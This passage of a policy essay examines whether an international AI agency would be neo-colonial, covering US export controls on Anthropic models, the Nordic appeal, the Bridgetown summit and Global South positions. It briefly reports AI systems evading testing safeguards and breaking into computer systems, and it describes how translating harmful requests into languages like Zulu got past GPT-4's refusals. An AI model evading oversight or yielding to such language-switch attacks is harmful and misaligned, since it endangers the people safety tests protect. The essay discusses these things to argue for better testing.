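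American organisations got access back first, when the government let some of them use Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, which left no clear guidance for the next company.

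The direct harm abroad was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so few hospitals or businesses can have come to rely on it. In India there was "no direct impact yet", according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026).

The political effect was larger. Tejasvi Surya, an Indian member of parliament from the ruling party, complained that the United States had cut off every foreigner "overnight, without notice" (IANS, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). According to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) describes proposals in the Indian debate for a $5 billion annual fund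 and greater use of open-source models. India may be able to afford such a response, but most African governments could at best adopt an open model trained by someone else.

The department could easily do this again by the same legal method. Rozenshtein thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. But he doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export under existing law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would bring remote access to controlled technology under the export rules. If it became law, the department would have a much firmer legal basis for cutting any country off from a controlled American model.

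### Approval under unpublished rules

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order in which he asked companies to submit new frontier models voluntarily for government testing before release. The executive order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for the government's agreement before releasing them widely in July.

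In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies can hardly treat the government's requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he objects to using that power without a law, published standards or court review.

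The administration completed its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

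American control of models has practical consequences for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that the institute would not get early access to the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked the companies not to share them. It had reversed this decision by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which drew on a report in the Telegraph.

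Britain had no formal right to see the models or to appeal, even though it is a close American ally, has one of the world's most experienced testing institutes, and had been in the exempt group under the Diffusion rule. A testing institute in Kenya or Brazil could expect even less. So this kind of dependence is not limited to former colonies, though Britain's friends in Washington may help it win a reversal that poorer countries would not get.

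### Owning or renting

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), published in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares American AI policy with Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It argues that the United States leased nuclear expertise to other countries rather than sharing it, and kept the right to withdraw it, as Pakistan learned from decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme. The article sees the same arrangement in the AI stack, where Washington grants "sovereignty" to countries that use American chips and models, and can take it back.

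The comparison is a little unfair to Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied Pakistan's first research reactor, which started up in 1965 and kept running through the later sanctions. A supplier can stop selling fuel and parts, but it can't remove a reactor or what local engineers have learned from operating it. A closed AI model gives its users much less to keep. According to Tech Policy Press, the weights of the leading American models usually stay on servers in the United States, so foreign customers can use the models but never possess them.

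AI can also be easier to own than a reactor, because downloaded open-weight models and purchased chips keep working whatever the supplier's government decides. A country's independence therefore depends as much on which technology it chooses as on who supplies it. A ministry that rents a model over the internet is equally exposed whether the model is Chinese or American, but it would be fairly safe from both governments if it ran an American open-weight model on its own computers.

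### Altman's forum and the dialogue with China

On 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 returned, Sam Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and act as a check on the companies. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

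Altman wrote that everyone should be able to decide how best to use AI, but he did not settle how many seats each country would have, how countries would vote, or what would happen to a country that disagreed with a standard. If access depends on following the rules and only a few governments write them, the forum would share the main fault of the invented Compute Safety Organisation. His reference to financial standards is not reassuring either, since most countries that follow the FATF's rules have no vote on them.

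Chesterman and Hall thought the forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that Altman never mentioned the UN. Washington opposes a UN role in governing AI, which would explain the omission. American leadership could have an advantage, because the US government is best able to make the leading companies comply. The forum would be easier to defend if other members could outvote the United States on standards, and if a country that rejected a standard could still buy ordinary AI services.

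The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

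Other states are not part of this dialogue. Even the two governments may struggle to run it, because each has many bodies with a claim to take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, found that no American institution was clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating about their risks.

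This exclusion does little harm while the two powers discuss only their own laboratories and military systems. A limit on those would bind the two powers themselves and make other countries safer. The danger is that they may later agree on rules for everyone else. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries won some changes, but the final treaty kept the division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The United States and China could likewise decide that open-weight models above a certain level are too dangerous to publish, and then ask other countries to sign.

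### Whether an agency would be better than this

These events give defenders of an agency a good argument. American officials write the present controls alone, and sometimes in secret, so other governments can't always read the rules that affect them. The controls bind American companies directly and affect foreign customers through them. Foreign governments aren't asked for their consent, so they can't refuse it, and they can change the rules only by persuading the US government.

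It is less clear who gains from the controls. If they stop a serious cyberattack, people everywhere benefit. But the Commerce Department's spokesman said the department had worked to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). Foreign governments can reasonably suspect that both aims affect who gets access.

Most of the proposed agencies would be better than American control without an agency. Chesterman and Hall's coalition would impose no trade penalties. Belfield's agency would restrict chips, but its standards would be public, and a country could get the restrictions lifted by meeting them.

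An agency could nevertheless leave some countries with less freedom than they have now. American controls don't bind Chinese suppliers. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers with many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of use in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. These developers can switch models easily, so the figure overstates China's share of AI use worldwide, but it shows that Washington alone can't deny countries good AI. If the United States and China both joined a strict certification scheme, uncertified countries would lose access to Chinese models as an alternative.

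Critics can also reply that a bad alternative does not make an agency fair. A tenant is better off with a landlord who must give a month's notice than with one who can evict him at an hour's notice, but he still doesn't own the house. A government might sensibly join an unequal agency because American control is worse, and it could still call the agency neo-colonial, because that charge depends on what power the agency would have over its members.

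An agency might not replace American controls. The United States could join and keep its own export rules, as nuclear suppliers did. A Ghanaian company that wanted a large cluster of chips would then need to satisfy the agency's inspectors and still apply to Washington for a licence.

The founding treaty could prevent this by requiring members to sell chips and model access to any country that met the agency's standards, unless they gave an independent panel specific reasons to refuse. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security. Other countries would still be better off than they are now if that exception were narrow and had a time limit, but a broad one would make the requirement nearly worthless. Critics of a draft treaty should therefore examine what the United States would give up.

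The American government's best defence of its control over chips and models is security. Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids, and a government that learns of a dangerous weakness in such a model may have to act within hours. The country where the model's developer is based can act that quickly, which a council of 100 countries could not easily do, and other countries may be glad that it did.

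But security does not explain why the June order singled out foreigners. If Fable 5 was a cyber weapon, it was dangerous in the hands of an American criminal too, and a hospital in Accra needed protection as much as one in Chicago. The choice of law probably explains part of this, because export controls apply to foreigners and Congress had not created a clear procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security, where outsiders find them harder to challenge.

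An agency could allow for emergencies by letting the government of the country where a model runs suspend it at once, for its own citizens as well as foreigners. The government would then have, say, 14 days to show its evidence to experts from several regions, who could end the suspension if the danger proved minor. Under that rule, the United States could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to show the experts its evidence by 26 June, the day it restored access to Mythos 5, but only for American organisations.

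## What governments of the Global South have asked for

Most people who call an AI agency neo-colonial are scholars and campaigners. Governments of the Global South have stated their own positions publicly since 2024. They often complain about being excluded, but they hardly ever object to international rules as such. When European leaders asked the UN's members in September 2026 to consider an institution that could verify compliance, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign.

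### Accra, Rio and New Delhi

African Union ministers endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Accra in July 2024. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and mostly concerns what African governments should do themselves: train people, collect data in African languages, build computing infrastructure, attract investment, and amend laws that do not yet cover AI. The ministers also wanted Africa to have a larger part in making international rules, but they took no position on whether there should be an inspectorate.

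In Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund of public, private and charitable money to pay for some of this. That is about 400 times what the IAEA spent on technical cooperation in 2024.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN to have the central role, and they wanted easier access to AI technology and its components. They also insisted on each country's right to make its own AI rules. A central role for the UN is compatible with that right only while the UN has little power over AI, since a UN body that could order changes to a Chinese or Indian model would limit it. The leaders did not say which they would give up if the two conflicted. They also warned that too many separate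 initiatives would weaken global governance, but less than three weeks later China proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

In February 2026 India hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South. Guterres told delegates that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). Sam Altman said there that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, but governments did not take up his suggestion. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on voluntary cooperation, including wider access to basic AI resources, shared tools for making AI trustworthy, and help with skills.

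Both the United States and China endorsed the summit's declaration. Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he almost certainly did not consider the declaration a form of it. The long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of what developing countries would accept from an agency. The government of India, which hosted the summit, had decided in November 2025 that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being, so it would have been odd for it to ask for an international one three months later.

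The UN's capacity-building network is a better guide to what governments will put effort into. By the time of the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions for it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Six were African (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five Asian (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others were Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia, the only EU member. The idea first gained momentum when Saudi Arabia and Kenya jointly called for it at the General Assembly. Developing countries have also welcomed the UN's scientific panel. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, expects the panel's work to help all countries engage with AI "on an equal footing".

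### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal on 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

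- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and evaluators they trust.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

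Standards and verification are two of the IAEA's main jobs, so the third request comes close to an "IAEA for AI". Two years earlier, the UN's advisory body had found little interest among governments in such an agency.

The appeal's first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, along with leaders or foreign ministers from Singapore, Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The first list included nobody from Latin America, the Caribbean, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, China or the United States. Two months later, 32 states and the Commission supported the appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

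Ramaphosa's signature on the appeal is fairly good evidence that his government sees some use in an international institution that can verify what AI developers do. Leaders could ignore the appeal without consequence, and South Africa has rejected other international proposals. It refused to sign the Osaka Track in 2019 and voted against Russia's fuel reserve in Vienna. Critics of Western rule-making could still point out that two Nordic governments launched the appeal and that leaders who endorsed it later had to accept the text as it stood.

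The leaders agreed only to "explore" an institution, which is not evidence that any of them would accept a particular one. They did not say who would have votes, whether the United States and China would have to admit inspectors, or what would happen to a country that stayed away, and those matters would decide whether the institution was neo-colonial. They did say that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Ruto and Ramaphosa could hold the other leaders to that when somebody drafts a treaty.

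### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados, a Caribbean island of fewer than 300,000 people, hosted the next attempt with the UN. The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety took place on 23 November 2026, partly online. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, more than 250 people took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda.

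According to Global Issues, Amandeep Gill told reporters that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that September, up from three in 2017. He also said that, by the World Bank's count, high-income countries had 500 teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents, while low-income countries had six. A country without such a team may learn from a foreign company that its banks have been hacked, or may never find out.

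The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Sharing makes sense for small states because a university in Bridgetown might need several hundred chips for only one month of the year, and universities in Jamaica or Guyana could use them for the rest. No foreign cloud company could switch the chips off, although countries in a pool would still have to buy them under American export rules.

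Gill had said beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome, so the Call is not a bargain between governments, and it obliges nobody to pay. Its requests are also easy to support, because companies at the summit could agree that poor countries deserve more investment without giving anything up.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, thought it had heeded the Nordic appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, though she had an obvious interest in thinking so. Still, safety and inclusion conflicted less in Bridgetown than critics of safety work might expect. Mottley argued that the two are inseparable, because a country that can't understand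 and regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

### Guterres's framework

Guterres used the summit to ask member states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, Xinhua reported. According to allAfrica, it would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
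- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

Guterres, speaking of technology companies, also described one of AI's dangers as "power without responsibility", the phrase Nkrumah had used about those who practise neo-colonialism. He thought power used to pass from one country to another but was now passing from states to a few firms and individuals, and that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were badly equipped to deal with this.

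The list could describe either a handbook or an agency with inspectors. Three days earlier, Gill had described something closer to a handbook. He said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Gill may have been reassuring governments that nobody would regulate them, while Guterres was promising citizens that somebody independent would watch the companies. These aims are hard to combine because, without a treaty, an overseer can examine a model in California only if the company or the American government agrees.

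If the framework served as a handbook, it would be no more neo-colonial than the UN's scientific panel, because Barbados could use the parts that suited it and ignore the rest. But a handbook also wouldn't give Barbados what Mottley asked for.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before his November 2027 deadline for the framework. Governments will have one obvious chance to work on it before that deadline, at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. Attendance should not be the difficulty, given his statement that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant discussions outside the UN system, because UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

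### Mottley's emergency switch

Mottley's own request was more pointed than anything in the Call. Someone at the summit asked her whether a frontier laboratory should be liable if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both and said "it has to be a condition of the sale" that the buyer can say "that's it. No more" (allAfrica).

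The American government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Mottley wants countries that buy access to a model to be able to shut it off within their own borders. Blocking Barbadian internet connections would not be enough, because users can get around a block, and an agent attacking a Barbadian bank may be running on a server in Virginia for a customer in a third country, outside Barbados's jurisdiction. For a shutoff to work, the developer would have to respond to a request within minutes by suspending accounts registered in Barbados and stopping its agents from connecting to Barbadian networks.

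Barbados is a tiny market, and a company that disliked this condition could decline to sell there. Mottley therefore needs other countries to demand the same clause. An agency could put it into a standard contract that every member required. A company would find it much harder to abandon 150 countries than one. In this case, a binding international rule would increase a small state's control over its own affairs. No contract could control models that people had already downloaded, however.

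Governments could abuse the emergency clause in Mottley's proposal, though this is less of a worry in her own country, a democracy, than in some of its neighbours. Uganda's government shut down the internet during the 2021 election. A president who could turn off AI models in an "emergency" might declare one whenever the opposition was doing well. The clause would be safer if it covered only defined events, such as an attack on banks, hospitals or the power grid, and if the suspension lapsed after a few days unless a court renewed it.

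Caribbean governments have argued for being involved early. In September the Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, called for small island states to take part in global AI initiatives from the outset and warned that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

### Safety tests in more languages

The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel released a brief on AI capacity. The UN's innovation network (UNIN) summarises its main findings in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Like the World Bank, the panel thinks countries can benefit from AI without frontier models of their own. Systems built for particular tasks in health and farming have already brought documented gains. But models perform much worse in many languages that are rare in their training data, and their safety protections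 are easier to get around in some of these languages.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests largely with examples in English and a few other major languages, and the models do not always refuse the same requests in other languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, of Brown University, translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% got past its safeguards in English, but about half did in Zulu. GPT-4's successors refuse more consistently, and the panel's finding suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed.

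The panel notes that countries can use test questions written with native speakers to find out how a model behaves in their own languages, though it recommends no policy. This is a reason to test models in Nairobi, Bridgetown and Durban as well as London. A laboratory might sell South Africa a model that passes every test in English but explains in Zulu how to make a poison. A literal translation of the English test would catch some of these failures but miss a request that used local slang or farmers' own name for a pesticide.

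The weakness affects rich countries too. A criminal in Chicago who speaks no Zulu can use a translation program to put his request into Zulu and the answer back into English. American and European testers therefore need people who know these languages, so the countries where they are spoken can contribute to an agency as well as ask it for help. Including the South is usually defended as fair, and the panel's evidence suggests that it would also make safety tests better.

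This does not establish that there should be an agency. A network of national institutes could share questions and results without one, and developers could hire Zulu speakers themselves. Taking part in testing also does not give a country a vote on how much risk is acceptable, so Kenya could supply excellent evaluators to an organisation whose board ignored its views.

### Where governments disagree

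The governments of the Global South want different things. Small states such as Barbados and the Bahamas want protection from systems they will never build, and they need allies to get it. India wants its own AI industry and as little outside interference as possible. The United Arab Emirates buys tens of thousands of advanced chips, so it might be among the first countries outside the United States and China to receive inspectors, yet its foreign minister signed the Nordic appeal. Kazakhstan signed it too, two months after joining WAICO, so at least one government saw no need to choose between a European initiative and a Chinese one.

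These governments differ most clearly on weapons. In the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community made a similar declaration that September, as did West African states in Freetown in April 2024. India, the largest developing country, voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on the subject. On the question where AI most resembles nuclear weapons, dozens of developing countries have asked for more international law than the great powers will accept, while India has sided with the great powers. Guterres repeated in Bridgetown that machines which choose whom to kill are "absolutely unacceptable", though the summit's agenda did not cover them.

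### Governments and their own citizens

Civil society groups often want limits on the governments that speak for them abroad. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 restricted facial recognition in public places but left exceptions for the police. Brazilian digital rights groups had campaigned for a complete ban on police use. In India, the activist S. Q. Masood challenged the police's use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, tracks such systems across India and wants the police to stop using them.

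BRICS leaders insist on national rule-making, which would leave all these disputes to national politics. That may be right in Brazil, where campaigners can lobby senators, and in India, where they can sue, but it offers much less to people in Iran or Belarus. The texts from New Delhi, Helsinki and Bridgetown would not help them much either, because an inspectorate for frontier AI would examine models' capabilities before release, while police cameras run on older and cheaper software. Campaigners in the South who care most about surveillance therefore have little to gain from an "IAEA for AI", and they can reasonably resent the attention it gets without thinking it colonial.

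### What the public thinks

Surveys provide limited evidence of attitudes to international regulation. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted this to include international laws. The respondents came from online panels, so those in Nigeria and India were better educated and more urban than the general population.

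In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own government and others to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 55% for their own government, 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These medians mostly reflect richer countries, since only nine of the 25 were in the Global South, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In India, 89% trusted their own government.

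The surveys suggest that many people like the idea of international rules and that fewer would trust either AI superpower to write them. But neither survey included a question about an agency, and support for "international laws" may reflect little more than a general wish for action. A more useful survey would describe two agencies with the same inspectors, one where the countries with the most AI hold most of the seats and one where every country has one vote. It could then ask people in Kenya, India and Brazil whether their country should join either, both or neither. If most chose "neither", critics who reject any agency would have public support. A large gap in support between the two agencies would mean that people cared mainly about who was in charge.

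### Less regulation or a share in writing it

Governments of the Global South have mostly asked for a say in writing the rules, and for the skills and computing power they need to make that say count. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to comment on "the rules that affect them". In the same conversation she said that the horse had "already bolted" and that it would take new laws to limit the concentration of power. Her remarks suggest that she does not regard international regulation as a colonial imposition.

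The main exception is the BRICS leaders' defence of national rule-making, which India and China in particular have the means to carry out. But the BRICS leaders also asked for a larger role for the UN. Only the US government rejected global governance outright.

Critics can still reply that presidents sign appeals for many reasons. Kenya wants investment from Europe and America, and signing a Nordic appeal carries no political risk for Ruto at home. Some governments may also have kept quiet about an agency because nobody has yet shown them a draft. Their consent to a principle is little evidence of whether they would accept Belfield's chip restrictions or the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose, and many would probably refuse both.

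Whether these governments get more than a principle depends on who first drafts the founding text of the institution that the 32 states have agreed to explore. If officials in Helsinki and Oslo write it, Kenya and South Africa will be commenting on someone else's text, as 40 governments did on the American draft of the IAEA Statute in 1955. Both countries signed the appeal early enough to ask to write the first draft themselves.
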